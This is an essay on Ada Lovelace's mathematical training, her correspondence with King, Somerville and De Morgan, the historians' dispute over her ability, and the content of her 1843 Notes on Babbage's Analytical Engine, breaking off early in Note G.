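# Ada Lovelace as a mathematician: her training, her work with Charles Babbage and the 1843 translation

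## Her early education, her meeting with Babbage and the two machines

Ada Lovelace (1815–1852) was an English countess who published one substantial work, an 1843 translation of a paper about the Analytical Engine. The mathematician Charles Babbage had designed this calculating machine but never built it. She added seven Notes, together longer than the paper, and the last sets out step by step how the machine would calculate a difficult sequence of fractions. Many people call that calculation the first computer program. Historians study her because of it, and because they disagree about how much mathematics she knew and how much of the work was Babbage's.

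She was the only legitimate child of the poet Lord Byron, who left England for good when she was four months old. Her mother, Lady Byron, brought her up. She was Ada Byron until she married William King in 1835, and became Countess of Lovelace in 1838, when he became an earl.

Lady Byron, who had studied Euclid as a girl with William Frend, a mathematician and family friend, did much of her daughter's early teaching herself. According to *The early mathematical education of Ada Lovelace* (Hollings, Martin and Rice, 2017), a study of the family's papers, Lady Byron thought that learning to think mattered more than memorizing. At five Lovelace was adding columns of five or six rows of figures for a governess. At ten she was stuck on working out how many rations of bread 1,200 men need a month if 750 men get 22,500. She complained to her mother that her book "does not teach as well as you do".

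Lovelace began studying geometry at twelve. One of her books was C. W. Pasley's *Practical Geometry*, a manual for military instructors that taught the subject through instructions for technical drawing, without explicit algebra or Euclid's proofs. In January 1829 Lady Byron summed up her daughter's knowledge as "some general ideas of the value of numbers, without facility in working them". Hollings and colleagues found little evidence for the popular story that Lady Byron forced mathematics on her daughter to keep her from becoming a poet like her father.

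### The Difference Engine, June 1833

Lovelace met Babbage at a party on 5 June 1833, during her first London season, when she was seventeen and he was forty-one. He invited her and her mother, Lady Byron, to see the finished part of his Difference Engine, a machine for producing mathematical tables without human error. They went on 17 June, going by a letter of 21 June in which Lady Byron told Dr William King, a physician and friend, that they had gone "last Monday". *This 'Countess of Computing' wrote the first computer program* (Thornton, 2022) also puts twelve days between the two meetings, though some accounts place the demonstration at the party itself.

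The machine they saw stood about 29 inches high and had some 2,000 brass parts and a handle. Lady Byron called it a "thinking machine". She reported that it had squared and cubed several numbers and found the root of a quadratic equation, and admitted to "faint glimpses" of how it worked.

It worked by the method of differences, which replaces multiplication with repeated addition. Rojas (2023), in *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer*, uses the square numbers to show how:

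| Number (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (n²) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| First difference | | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Second difference | | | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first differences are the gaps between neighbouring squares: 4 − 1 = 3, 9 − 4 = 5, 16 − 9 = 7. The second differences are the gaps between those gaps, and they are always 2, because the gap between n² and (n + 1)² is 2n + 1, which grows by 2 each time n grows by 1. After the first few squares, the rest can therefore be calculated by addition alone. Adding 2 to 7 gives the next gap, 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25.

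The same method works for any polynomial, because if you take differences enough times you always reach a constant. It also works approximately for logarithms, sines and most other functions that people wanted in tables, since a polynomial can match such a function closely over a short range. When the error grows too large, the operator enters new starting values.

Babbage gave each order of difference its own column of stacked wheels, one for each decimal digit. As the operator turned the handle, the machine added the number on each column to the number on the next. Babbage liked to mystify his guests with the machine. Lady Byron watched it count 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10,000, and then, as she half remembered it, jump to 10,002, 10,005 and 10,009. It seemed to her that the law of the machine had a hidden change in it, which raised the alarming possibility that the sun might not rise tomorrow.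 Stein (1985), in *Ada*, the first biography to look closely at Lovelace's science, explains that Babbage could arrange for an extra column to join in after a set number of turns. Lady Byron's figures fit this exactly, rising by 2, then 3, then 4, as they would if a new column holding a constant 1 had begun adding to the difference.

It is unclear how much of this Lovelace followed. Frend's daughter Sophia, who was there, wrote that "Miss Byron, young as she was, understood its working". But Sophia, by then Sophia De Morgan, was writing decades later, and she called the machine the Analytical Engine, which did not yet exist when Lovelace saw the machine. As Stein points out, the only understanding recorded at the time is Lady Byron's.

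The historian Doron Swade went further in *The Cogwheel Brain* (2000). He argued that Lovelace did not study the theory of finite differences until 1841, so she lacked the mathematics to understand the engine when she first saw it. By the same reasoning, she could not have followed the long article on the engine that Dionysius Lardner, a popular science lecturer, published in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1834.

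Hollings and colleagues replied by going back to Lardner's article. Only eight of its 64 pages deal with the method of differences, which Lardner explains through one long worked example in arithmetic, without theory. Another fourteen describe the dials and wheels, and most of the rest is about the labour of making tables by hand and the case for finishing the engine. Lardner said he was writing for "readers unskilled in mathematics". The article therefore required about as much mathematics as the table of squares does, and Lovelace knew that much. She had also been to Lardner's lectures and seen the machine. In September 1834 she recommended the article to Dr King, and thought he would understand a great part of it even without having seen the engine. Nobody tested her understanding of the article, but Swade's argument fails.

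### Dr King's reading course

By then King had been directing her studies for six months. In March 1834 she had written to him that she wanted to learn astronomy and optics but could not, "for want of a thorough acquaintance with the elementary parts of Mathematics". She also wanted to study partly as penance, because she had tried to elope with a tutor and hoped that hard work would steady her. King thought mathematics ideal for this because it could not lead to "objectionable thoughts".

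He prescribed what he had studied at Cambridge twenty-five years earlier: Euclid, then trigonometry from an appendix to Euclid and a textbook by Samuel Vince, and only then algebra. He wanted her to master each proposition from the figure alone, write it out, repeat it by heart, and carry the figure on a card when she went for a walk.

She was soon doing four new propositions a day, from a more modern edition than the one King had recommended. On 13 April she sent him a question of her own. In a right-angled triangle, the squares on the two shorter sides together equal the square on the longest side, by Pythagoras' theorem. She asked whether the same is true of equilateral triangles drawn on the sides.

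It does: an equilateral triangle with side s has area (√3/4)s², so multiplying a² + b² = c² by √3/4 gives the result.

Her question was harder than it looks from that line, because she wanted a proof using only the first book of Euclid, and Euclid does not cover the areas of similar figures until Book VI. King replied that she would soon puzzle him. He guessed, correctly, that the property holds for all similar figures, but admitted that he had sat down to work it out and "had not time". He explained that at Cambridge only the top few students went beyond the set books. She had reached the limit of what he could teach in about seven weeks.

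That autumn she began teaching the two daughters of her mother's friend Lady Gosford, and sent one of them geometry proofs by post. She told this pupil, "You should never select an indirect proof, when a direct one can be given," in a letter quoted in *Untangling the Tale of Ada Lovelace* (Wolfram, 2015).

### Mary Somerville and the sine of a difference

Mary Somerville, a largely self-taught Scottish mathematician thirty-five years older than Lovelace, could teach her more advanced mathematics. Somerville had become well known in 1831 for *The Mechanism of the Heavens*, an English version of Laplace's work on the motions of the planets.

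Accounts disagree about when Lovelace met Somerville and whether Somerville introduced her to Babbage. EHU (2025), a biographical page from the University of the Basque Country, says Lovelace met Somerville at seventeen, which would mean 1833. The Victorian Web says Somerville "perhaps" introduced her to Babbage. Hollings and colleagues say without qualification that the Somervilles made the introduction, but they also date the two women's first meeting to about the spring of 1834. Both statements cannot be right if Lovelace met Babbage in June 1833. Stein looked for evidence that Lovelace knew Somerville before the spring of 1834 and found none. The earliest letter Stein cites is from 7 June 1834, when Somerville offered to visit.

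So Lovelace almost certainly met Babbage before she met Somerville. The story that Somerville introduced them may go back to Somerville's son, Woronzow Greig, who wrote in his recollections that Lovelace went to Babbage's evening parties with his mother and sisters and "thus she commenced an acquaintance" with Babbage. She did go with them, but she had already been there before.

Somerville, King and Frend were family friends who suggested books to Lovelace, and she wrote to them when she got stuck. Somerville recalled that Lovelace "always wrote to me for an explanation when she met with any difficulty". None of the three gave her regular lessons or took payment, so Hollings and colleagues think it is misleading to call them tutors, as many writers do with Somerville.

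One of those letters has become a piece of evidence in the argument about her ability. On 1 November 1835, four months after her wedding, Lovelace was working through a textbook by the French mathematician Legendre, in a copy she had borrowed from Somerville and forgotten to return. The book gave one formula for the sine of a sum and another for its cosine. The first can be written:

sin(a + b) = (sin a cos b + cos a sin b) / R

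R is the radius of the circle. Textbooks then defined a sine as the length of a line in a circle of any size, whereas modern textbooks set R = 1 and leave it out of the formulas. Legendre then said that the formulas for a − b "may easily be deduced" from the two for a + b. "Now however *easily* deduced," Lovelace wrote, "I have not succeeded in doing it."

The answer is to put −b in place of b. Turning an angle the other way changes the sign of its sine and leaves its cosine alone, so sin(−b) = −sin b and cos(−b) = cos b, and the first formula becomes:

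sin(a − b) = (sin a cos b − cos a sin b) / R

Somerville explained this tactfully. Two and a half weeks later Lovelace was back with a similar question. This time the book wrote a as (a − b) + b, which gave two equations. With S short for sin(a − b) and C for cos(a − b), they are:

R sin a = S cos b + C sin b

R cos a = C cos b − S sin b

Lovelace asked how to get S from these two equations, and told Somerville she was afraid that "you must think me a great dunce". If you multiply the first equation by cos b and the second by sin b, then subtract, the terms in C cancel. Since sin²b + cos²b = R², what remains is the formula she wanted.

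Stein found the exchange "rather startling". She thought it showed that Lovelace had not got very far and, despite hard work, did not find it easy to handle symbols. Stein wrote that the principle of substituting one expression for another "would continue to elude her".

Hollings and colleagues answer that Stein did not ask what Lovelace had been taught. King had referred her to Vince, who treated trigonometry geometrically. Rice (2024), in *An Enchantress of Number?*, reproduces Vince's proof, in which he draws the sum and difference of two angles in a single figure, drops perpendiculars, and works out the sines from similar triangles. He uses no negative angles and makes no substitutions, so a student trained this way has no reason to think of −b as an angle. On this view, Lovelace had merely overlooked the importance of two formulas that Legendre had introduced a few pages earlier.

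This explains the first letter well but the second less completely, because the difficulty there is ordinary algebra, eliminating an unknown from a pair of equations, and doesn't involve negative angles. Her training helps explain that difficulty too, since algebra came last on King's list and Vince hardly used it. The two sides are closer than they sound, since both accept that Lovelace was poor at algebra in 1835. Stein attributed this to a lack of aptitude, while Hollings and colleagues attribute it to a lack of teaching. Two letters by a nineteen-year-old can't settle which is right, and the test is how she did once somebody taught her properly.

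That took another five years. In 1836 she moved on to spherical geometry and asked Somerville to find her solid models of circles on a sphere. She also had three children between 1836 and 1839 and practised the harp for hours a day. In a June letter from those years, she described her progress in mathematics as "a very snail's pace".

### The Analytical Engine

Meanwhile, work on Babbage's Difference Engine had stopped. His engineer, Joseph Clement, quit in 1833 after a quarrel over money and kept the drawings and most of the parts. Babbage didn't get them back for almost two years, and by then he had dropped the project for a machine he thought better, the Analytical Engine.

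The Analytical Engine began with Babbage's idea of feeding the Difference Engine's results back into its last column of differences, so that it could calculate functions other than polynomials. He called this the engine "eating its own tail". But every column in the Difference Engine had to add as well as hold a number, so each needed its own mechanism for carrying digits, which was expensive. In the new design, Babbage separated the two jobs. The store held the numbers, one to a column, with up to fifty digits each in some drafts, and the mill did the arithmetic. He called each column of the store a Variable, and these were labelled V1, V2, V3 and so on.

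From 1836 he planned to control all this with punched cards, which he took from the Jacquard loom, where they determined the pattern in the cloth. Operation cards set the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide. Variable cards selected the columns that supplied the numbers and the one that received the result. Number cards fed in new numbers from outside.

Calculating (V1 + V2) × V3 takes two operation cards. The first sets the mill to add, and the variable cards bring it the numbers on V1 and V2 and send the sum to an empty column, V4. The second sets the mill to multiply, and the variable cards bring it the numbers on V4 and V3 and send the product to V5.

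The Difference Engine could only add in one fixed pattern, and the operator could change only the starting numbers. The Analytical Engine could do any of the four arithmetic operations in any order and use its results in later steps. The operator changed the calculation by changing the cards. Wolfram notes that Babbage also worked out how a result the machine had just reached could determine its next step.

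Lovelace heard about the idea early, at a dinner at Somerville's in November 1834, according to EHU. Fuegi and Francis (2003), in *Lovelace and Babbage and the creation of the 1843 notes*, add that Babbage gave her engineering drawings so that she could understand his newest designs.

By 1842 neither machine had been built. The government had spent about £17,000 on the Difference Engine and had only the fragment that Lovelace saw in 1833. The Analytical Engine existed only as drawings, which Babbage kept revising. The best known of them, Plan 25, dates from August 1840, just before he went to Turin to lecture on the machine and look for support abroad. In 1842 the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, wrote, "What shall we do to get rid of Mr. Babbage". When the two men met on 11 November, Babbage spent more time attacking the government than describing his new engine. Peel formally withdrew support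 the following March.

### Letters to Babbage before 1843

Lovelace's friendship with Babbage in these years was mostly social. She went to his Saturday parties, where he tried to interest her in the Silver Lady, a mechanical doll. Toole (1992), who edited Lovelace's letters in *Ada, the Enchantress of Numbers*, thinks she much preferred the engine. Their correspondence then lapsed for more than a year and a half.

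She wrote to him again in November 1839, four months after the birth of her third child. She had quite made up her mind "to have some instruction next year in Town", but the difficulty was to find the man. "I have a peculiar way of learning," she wrote, and it would take a peculiar man to teach her. She did not want to sound conceited, but she believed she could go as far as she liked in mathematics.

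Stein reads this as a hint that Babbage should teach her himself. If so, he did not take it. He replied on 29 November that he was very busy, that her taste for mathematics was "so decided that it ought not to be checked", and that he had asked around and found nobody. She reminded him in February and asked him to keep her name out of his enquiries. By the summer of 1840 she had a teacher, Augustus De Morgan, the professor of mathematics at University College London. Stein thinks the arrangement probably came through De Morgan's wife, Sophia, who had watched Lovelace look at the Difference Engine, rather than through Babbage.

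Her letters to Babbage got livelier after that. In 1840 she asked him whether the game of solitaire "admits of being put into a mathematical Formula, and solved". In January 1841 she invited him to Ockham, her husband's estate in Surrey, and told him to bring skates.

Fuegi and Francis believe that by the autumn of 1842 Lovelace and the inventor Charles Wheatstone probably knew more about the engines than anyone except Babbage and possibly Somerville. This is hard to check because most of her surviving letters to Babbage date from the summer of 1843.

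## Learning calculus by letter from Augustus De Morgan

De Morgan taught Lovelace mostly by post, from about July 1840 to January 1842. She read his textbooks and his articles in the *Penny Cyclopædia*, did the exercises, and sent him her working with questions about what she had not understood. They also met when she was in London, at her house in St James's Square or his in Gower Street. He seems to have taken no money, though he thanked her for partridges, pheasants and a hare. In July 1840 she told her mother that "the professor suits me exceedingly well".

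Hollings, Martin and Rice (2017), in *The Lovelace–De Morgan mathematical correspondence*, count 63 surviving letters, 43 of them by Lovelace. Rice later put the number at 66 in CSHPM Notes, a column on the history of mathematics, without explaining the difference. The letters overrepresent her difficulties, because she mostly wrote when she was stuck. Many lack a year, which has misled her biographers.

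### From algebra to differential equations

Lovelace wanted to start on calculus at once. De Morgan soon found that she lacked much of the algebra and trigonometry it needs, and warned her that she would have to keep stopping to catch up. By September 1840 she was studying algebra, trigonometry and a chapter of his calculus textbook, and practising differentiation, all at the same time. For the practice she paid £2 12s 6d for a rare book of examples by George Peacock, who had taught De Morgan at Cambridge. She complained that she was slow, and De Morgan told her to "never estimate progress by the number of pages".

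That autumn she studied functions and infinite series. Over the winter she moved on to limits, continuity and Taylor's theorem, which turns a function into a series of powers. The lessons then stopped for about four months, apparently because of distressing news about her father. She took up integration in the summer of 1841. In August she skipped ahead to a later chapter and wrote a set of papers on accelerated motion, admitting that she had "run a little riot". She reached complex numbers in September and second-order differential equations in November.

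She also seems to have first read about Bernoulli numbers, the sequence she used in Note G, in November 1841. De Morgan's encyclopedia article on complex numbers had led her to another, "Operation", which refers readers to a third, "Numbers of Bernoulli". Hollings and colleagues infer from her last substantial letter that she followed these references. She may have seen the numbers earlier, since they also appear in Peacock's book, which she had owned for a year. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Lovelace-De Morgan Correspondence*, an index of the papers, lists a sheet that seems to deal with their generating function, but it is undated.

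### What she found difficult

She started from a low level. In the late summer of 1840 De Morgan sent her a formula for curves that pass through three given points, and she replied on 13 September that she did not know what "equation to a curve" meant. The phrase means an equation that is true of the coordinates of every point on the curve. De Morgan explained it with a circle. If you measure x and y from the centre, they are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the radius a, so x² + y² = a².

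She had trouble with graphs for the same reason. She plotted y = x² correctly, by drawing a vertical line of length x² at each value of x, but she thought the vertical lines represented the function and could not see what the curve through their ends had to do with it. None of her earlier textbooks had covered coordinates. After De Morgan explained them, she asked no more questions of this kind in her surviving letters.

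A year later her mistakes were more advanced. De Morgan had asked her to prove that dy/dx = y/x only when y = ax, where a is a constant. She argued that a derivative is a limit and a limit is fixed, so y/x must be fixed too. She defended this argument on 15 August 1841, insisting that a derivative was as fixed "as anything under the sun can be".

The argument fails because a derivative usually changes with x. The derivative of x², for example, is 2x, which is 2 when x = 1 and 6 when x = 3. A sound proof separates the variables to get dy/y = dx/x, then integrates to get log y = log x + constant, so y is a fixed multiple of x. De Morgan had already sent her a proof by logarithms. Lovelace raised the objection about x² herself in the same letter, writing that it was perhaps what spoiled her argument, and six days later she conceded. She also began to accuse the textbook of an error in an integral,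 saw as she wrote out the working that the error was hers, and left the whole passage in.

Her slips in algebra lasted longer. In November 1840 she thought she had found a misprint in Peacock's derivative of x²(a + x)³(b − x)⁴, where one factor contained −9x² and she had −x². She had left out the minus sign in the derivative of (b − x)⁴, which is −4(b − x)³ because b − x falls as x rises. The x² coefficients should add up to −2 − 3 − 4 = −9, but without that sign they add up to −2 − 3 + 4 = −1. De Morgan gave her a simpler case to remember, that the derivative of e⁻ˣ is −e⁻ˣ.

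She forgot it. Hollings (2023), in *Transcripts of Folios 1-179*, gives her letter of 4 November 1841, in which she tried to solve this equation, where X is any function of x:

d²u/dx² − u = X

Lovelace wrote u as Keˣ + K′e⁻ˣ and let K and K′ vary with x, which is the right method, but she differentiated e⁻ˣ as if it had no minus sign. She could see which two equations would give the book's answer, but not how to get both. When De Morgan corrected her, she could not think how she had been "so negligent", and blamed private worries. After sixteen months she was working on university mathematics, but still making a mistake she had made in her fourth month.

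### What she questioned

Lovelace did not take her textbooks on trust. Most of the misprints she reported were real, and over the winter of 1840–41 she corrected De Morgan himself. They were discussing this series:

1 + x²/(2) + x⁴/(2·3·4) + x⁶/(2·3·4·5·6) + …

When x is 1,000, the terms of the series grow enormously before they start to shrink, and Lovelace tried to find where the shrinking begins. Her first answer was wrong because she had overlooked that the series has only even powers. De Morgan's general method gave the 503rd term, while a direct check gave the 502nd. He attributed the difference to rounding a square root. She showed that rounding could not account for it, and on 4 January 1841 wrote that she was "presumptuous enough to think" he had made a mistake.

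De Morgan had divided the nth term by the one before it, but his argument needed the next term divided by the nth. The ratio he needed is x²/(2n(2n − 1)). With x = 1,000, it is 1,000,000/999,000 for n = 500, which is more than 1, and 1,000,000/1,003,002 for n = 501, which is less than 1. The 502nd term is therefore the first to be smaller than the one before it. De Morgan replied that Lovelace was right.

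A more serious objection came in November 1840, when she was reading his proof of the binomial theorem:

(1 + x)ⁿ = 1 + nx + (n(n − 1)/2)x² + …

When n is a positive whole number, you can check the binomial expansion of (1 + x)ⁿ by multiplying out. De Morgan wanted to prove it for fractions and negative numbers as well. He called the series φ(n) and showed that φ(n) × φ(m) = φ(n + m) for whole numbers. He then laid down the principle that if algebraic operations give a certain result when the letters stand for whole numbers, they must give the same result for fractions, irrational numbers and negative numbers. This extended the rule to every n, so the series had to be a power, cⁿ, and setting n = 1 gave c = 1 + x.

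Lovelace thought this assumption "somewhat a large one", and more in need of proof than many things that mathematicians prove with great care. She acknowledged that the trouble might lie in "a beginner's mind". She may have been applying a lesson from De Morgan, who had warned her a month earlier not to trust a pattern just because it keeps working. His example was x² + x + 41, which is prime for every whole number x from 0 to 39 but equals 41 × 41 when x = 40.

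His defence was that the rules of algebra are the same for fractions as for whole numbers. No step in multiplying out (a + b)(a + b) depends on a and b being whole, so the result cannot depend on it either.

Peacock had published a stronger version in 1830 as the principle of the permanence of equivalent forms, according to which the general rules of arithmetic stay true whatever the symbols stand for. Many British mathematicians accepted it because it let them use negative and imaginary numbers without first settling what such numbers were. In October 1843 the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton discovered quaternions, which have the form a + bi + cj + dk, where i, j and k are three different square roots of −1. Because ij = k but ji = −k, quaternions don't obey the rule that ab = ba, which holds for all real and complex numbers. Peacock's principle therefore fails in its strong form.

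Quaternions did not settle Lovelace's own objection, though, because she was asking about the step from whole numbers to fractions. That step is valid in De Morgan's proof because the coefficients of each power of x on the two sides are polynomials in m and n, and polynomials that agree for all whole numbers agree everywhere. De Morgan did not give her this reason, so she was right that a proof was missing, even though the theorem was true.

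In February 1841 she queried a remark in his textbook about the mean value theorem, which he used to prove Taylor's theorem:

φ(a + h) = φ(a) + hφ′(a + θh)

Here φ′ is the derivative of φ, and θ is some number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, a smooth arc always has a tangent somewhere that is parallel to its chord. De Morgan had added that θ depends on a and h, and Lovelace could not see why this was true or why it mattered. He answered by solving the equation for θ, using the inverse of φ′, the function that undoes it. "Say that this is not a function of a and h, if you dare," he wrote beside the result.

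But φ′ may not have an inverse. If the graph of φ is a straight line, for instance, φ′ is constant and every value of θ works. Hollings and colleagues therefore call her doubts well founded, and think that spotting the mistake must have made her more confident. Her next letter, however, in a transcript from the Clay Mathematics Institute (2023), shows that she did not spot it. She told De Morgan that he had shown the point "very clearly", and repeated only that she did not see the use of it.

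Lovelace had been reading De Morgan's article on complex numbers (a + b√−1), which can represent points on a plane. In a letter of 19 September 1841, she wrote that a similar algebra for three-dimensional geometry should follow, and that algebra might extend from there "into some unknown region, & so on ad-infinitum possibly". In CSHPM Notes, Rice calls this a strikingly accurate prediction that foreshadowed quaternions.

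He does not mention there that half of it was De Morgan's. In the article, De Morgan pointed out that nobody had yet extended the algebra to three dimensions but that somebody might one day, and Lovelace acknowledged the hint in the same letter. Her own contribution was the idea of going beyond three, a good guess for which she had no method. According to Hollings and colleagues, nobody else considered that before 1843, when the search for a three-dimensional system led Hamilton to one with four. They also suggest that she could guess so freely because she did not know how hard even three dimensions had proved.

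### The misdated letters

Stein's biography gives a much worse impression of her algebra. It places Lovelace in November 1842, shortly before she began the translation, failing at an elementary exercise from De Morgan's algebra textbook. She had to show that the function

φ(x) = ½(aˣ + a⁻ˣ)

satisfies the equation

φ(x + y) + φ(x − y) = 2φ(x)φ(y)

All you have to do is substitute. The right-hand side becomes

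½(aˣ + a⁻ˣ)(aʸ + a⁻ʸ) = ½(aˣ⁺ʸ + a⁻ˣ⁻ʸ) + ½(aˣ⁻ʸ + a⁻ˣ⁺ʸ)

and the two terms on the right are φ(x + y) and φ(x − y).

Lovelace spent at least eleven days on this. She wrote that functional equations, in which the unknown is a function and not a number, were "complete Will-o'-the-Wisps" to her. Stein thought this showed the same inability to substitute that Lovelace had shown in her trigonometry questions of 1835, even after two years of De Morgan's teaching. If Stein were right, it would be hard to believe that Lovelace understood the mathematics of the Notes a few months later.

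Lovelace had misread the question. The second half of the exercise requires a proof that φ(x + y) = φ(x) + φ(y) has no solution except φ(x) = ax, and she managed that. She thought the first half required the same kind of proof, so she tried to work from the equation to its solution, putting 1 for x and then 1 for y. De Morgan explained that she only had to check the solution in the book, and that proving there was no other "would be above you". The misreading only partly excuses her, because the exercise was worded clearly enough.

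Stein also had the wrong year. Lovelace put only the day and month on her letters of 16 and 27 November. As *An Enchantress of Number?* explains, somebody in the twentieth century, possibly an archivist, pencilled "1842" on the first of them. But both letters belong to an exchange of six:

| Date on the letter | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Lovelace | She only half understands Chapter X, on functions |
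| Novr. 14/40 | De Morgan | He asks her to put her finger on the difficulty |
| 16 November | Lovelace | She explains "exactly" what it is and quotes the exercise |
| Friday | De Morgan | He gives her hints on functional equations |
| 27 November | Lovelace | She has solved the second half but not the first |
| Monday | De Morgan | He explains what the question meant and works it out |

Only De Morgan's letter of 14 November has a year, 1840. In it he answers several other questions from her letter of 10 November, including the one about Peacock's supposed misprint, so those two letters certainly belong together. It is very unlikely that she returned to the same exercise two years later, because in her letter of 16 November she answers the question De Morgan had asked two days earlier and goes back to the minus sign she had lost in Peacock's example. *De Morgan, Augustus*, the Bodleian Libraries'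 catalogue entry for these papers, also dates her letters to about 1840–41.

Lovelace therefore failed at this exercise about four months into her course. The new date removes the basis for Stein's claim that she still could not substitute in late 1842, but how good her algebra was by then is unknown, since no mathematical letters to De Morgan survive from that year. The nearest evidence is from November 1841, when she made an elementary slip in a much harder problem, a differential equation.

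### De Morgan's opinion of her

In December 1841 Lovelace told De Morgan's wife, Sophia, that she had been very unwell, and that one cause among many was "too much Mathematics". In January she wrote to De Morgan that she had done little work, and the lessons seem to have petered out then.

De Morgan gave his opinion of Lovelace in a confidential letter to Lady Byron dated 21 January 1844. He said he had never told Lovelace what he thought of her as a student, and had kept to "very good, quite right, and so on". But he wrote that her power of thinking about mathematics had from the beginning been "utterly out of the common way for any beginner, man or woman". If a young man about to go to Cambridge had shown the same power, De Morgan would have expected him to become an original mathematician, "perhaps of first rate eminence".

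Lovelace was determined to go beyond what was already known, and De Morgan thought her friends should consider whether to encourage her or hold her back. He warned in the letter that mathematics demanded a mental tension "beyond the strength of a woman's physical power of application" and might injure somebody in poor health.

De Morgan based his praise of Lovelace on her first questions about new subjects, not on her 1843 paper, which he called "a pretty thing enough". He thought extracts from those questions would convince a mathematician that she was capable of much more.

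De Morgan was a family friend, but he was writing in private and urging caution, so he had little reason to flatter Lovelace. Even so, Hollings and colleagues doubt that he was the best judge, and suggest that she might have improved faster with less praise and more criticism. But he did tell her that one of her proofs was circular, and that she should stop putting flourishes on the letter d.

Hollings and colleagues conclude that she knew enough mathematics to contribute to the 1843 paper but was probably not ready for research, mainly because her algebra was still weak. *An Enchantress of Number?* likewise describes her as able to write and understand the paper's mathematics, but no genius. In November 1841 De Morgan sent her one of his research papers, on the foundations of algebra. She had to ask him what the notation f⁻¹ meant, although she guessed correctly that it undoes f. Hollings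 and colleagues think she might have reached research level in another year or two at the same pace. This is speculation, since the lessons stopped and no original mathematics by her survives.

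## What the 1843 translation and Notes say, and how Note G works

In October 1842, about nine months after Lovelace's lessons with De Morgan ended, a Geneva journal published a paper in French on the Analytical Engine by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer. Menabrea's information came from Babbage. In *The Analytical Engine*, a chapter of his 1864 memoirs, Babbage recalled going to Turin in 1840 and discussing the engine with Menabrea, the astronomer Giovanni Plana and others.

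Late in 1842 Wheatstone invited Lovelace to translate Menabrea's paper. When Babbage found out, he asked why she had not written her own paper on a subject she knew so well. She replied that she had not thought of it, so he suggested that she add notes to Menabrea's. The translation filled 25 pages of *Scientific Memoirs*, a London journal of foreign papers in translation, and the seven Notes, signed only "A. A. L.", filled another 41. Accounts date publication to either August or October 1843. *An Enchantress of Number?* puts it at the end of the summer, which favours August, and October may be a confusion with the month of Menabrea's original.

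In *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq.*, Menabrea explained what the engine could calculate and said little about its mechanism. He wrote that it was "not a thinking being, but simply an automaton" which acted according to the laws imposed on it. He set out his examples in tables of numbered operations. The longest has eleven operations and no loops, according to Two-Bit History's *What Did Ada Lovelace's Program Actually Do?* (2018), a programmer's account of Note G.

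### Notes A to F

Note A, the first of Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator*, compares the two engines and considers operations in general. Lovelace defined an operation as "any process which alters the mutual relation of two or more ...", and the things did not have to be numbers. She thought mathematicians often confused operations with the things operated on, because they used the same symbols for both. In x³, for example, the 3 is an instruction to multiply, though it looks like a quantity.

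The engine kept operations separate from the numbers they acted on, so Lovelace suggested that it might also act on other things, if their relations followed rules that it could carry out. Her example was music. If such rules could express the relations between pitches, she wrote, the engine could produce "elaborate and scientific pieces of music", however long or complex. She gave no method for turning harmony into operations. She also wrote that she did not know whether Babbage had ever connected his invention with a general science of operations.

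Note A is less reliable on the history of the engines. Lovelace insisted that the ideas behind the Analytical Engine "might equally have occurred" if the Difference Engine had never existed. But Menabrea wrote, in the paper she was translating, that the Difference Engine gave rise to the Analytical Engine. Babbage's plan to feed the Difference Engine's results back into it supports Menabrea's account.

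In Note B, Lovelace explained how the cards keep operations and numbers apart. She put a = 5, n = 7 and x = 98 on three columns and asked for a·xⁿ, which is 5 × 98⁷. This takes seven multiplications, six to get 98⁷ and one to multiply it by 5. The operation cards specify these multiplications, which she wrote as 7(×), and only the variable cards specify the columns. With other cards, the engine could use the same three numbers to calculate a + n + x, which takes two additions, or x to the power an, which takes 34 multiplications.

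In *Interpreting Dreams of Abstract Machines*, a computer scientist's reading of the Notes, Sufrin (2015) points out that seven multiplications give a·x⁷, not a·xⁿ, so somebody would have to change the cards whenever n changed. Menabrea had described a better method, in which a counter starts at n − 1 and goes down by one after each multiplication until it reaches zero. Lovelace used a counter like this in Note G.

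Note C describes a way to use the same cards more than once. The cards hung over a prism, which turned to bring each one into action. Turning the prism backwards could bring back a card or a whole set of cards as often as the calculation needed. Lovelace added that weavers could also use this "backing" to make symmetrical patterns with fewer cards.

A column can hold several numbers in the course of a calculation, so a name like V4 is ambiguous. In Note D, Lovelace solved this by putting a small number in front of the V. ¹V4 is the first value to appear on column 4, ²V4 is the second, and ⁰V4 means that the column is at zero. If V1 holds 1, then subtracting 1 from the number on V4 becomes:

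²V4 = ¹V4 − ¹V1

Without the small numbers, this would be V4 = V4 − V1, which is false in ordinary algebra unless V1 is zero.

Lovelace tried the notation on Menabrea's longest example, a pair of equations with two unknowns. Solving them takes six multiplications, three subtractions and two divisions. Because the engine can do all the operations of one kind in a batch, three operation cards are enough. But each operation needs two variable cards to supply the numbers and one to receive the result, so the eleven operations need at least 33 variable cards.

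Note E introduces the cycle, Lovelace's word for any group of operations that the engine repeats. One cycle can contain another. Her example was dividing one series by another, which works like long division. Each term of the answer takes one division, followed by a multiplication and a subtraction for each of the p terms in the divisor. For n terms of the answer, she wrote:

n {(÷), p (×, −)}

She also described "varying cycles", in which the number of repetitions changes each time round. The calculation in Note G needs one of these.

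In Note F, Lovelace worked out how many cards the engine could save by repeating them. To solve ten equations with ten unknowns, you first eliminate one unknown from each neighbouring pair of equations. For each pair, the engine must work out ten new coefficients, each of which takes two multiplications and a subtraction. There are nine pairs, so the first round takes 9 × 10 = 90 of these groups of three operations. The next takes 8 × 9 = 72, and so on down to 1 × 2, for a total of 330 groups. Lovelace concluded that three operation cards could do the work of 330, but because each group contains three operations, they actually replace 990.

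She thought the engine would be most useful for calculations that were too long for people to do reliably. Astronomers had published rival values for about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the moon's motion. The values agreed exactly for only 101 of them, and for 14 they differed even in sign.

### What the engine cannot do

Lovelace began Note G by warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that people tend to overrate what they find interesting or remarkable in a new subject, and then to undervalue it "by a sort of natural reaction" when they discover their mistake.

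Lovelace added that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could carry out any process that people knew how to order. It could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate "any analytical relations or truths".

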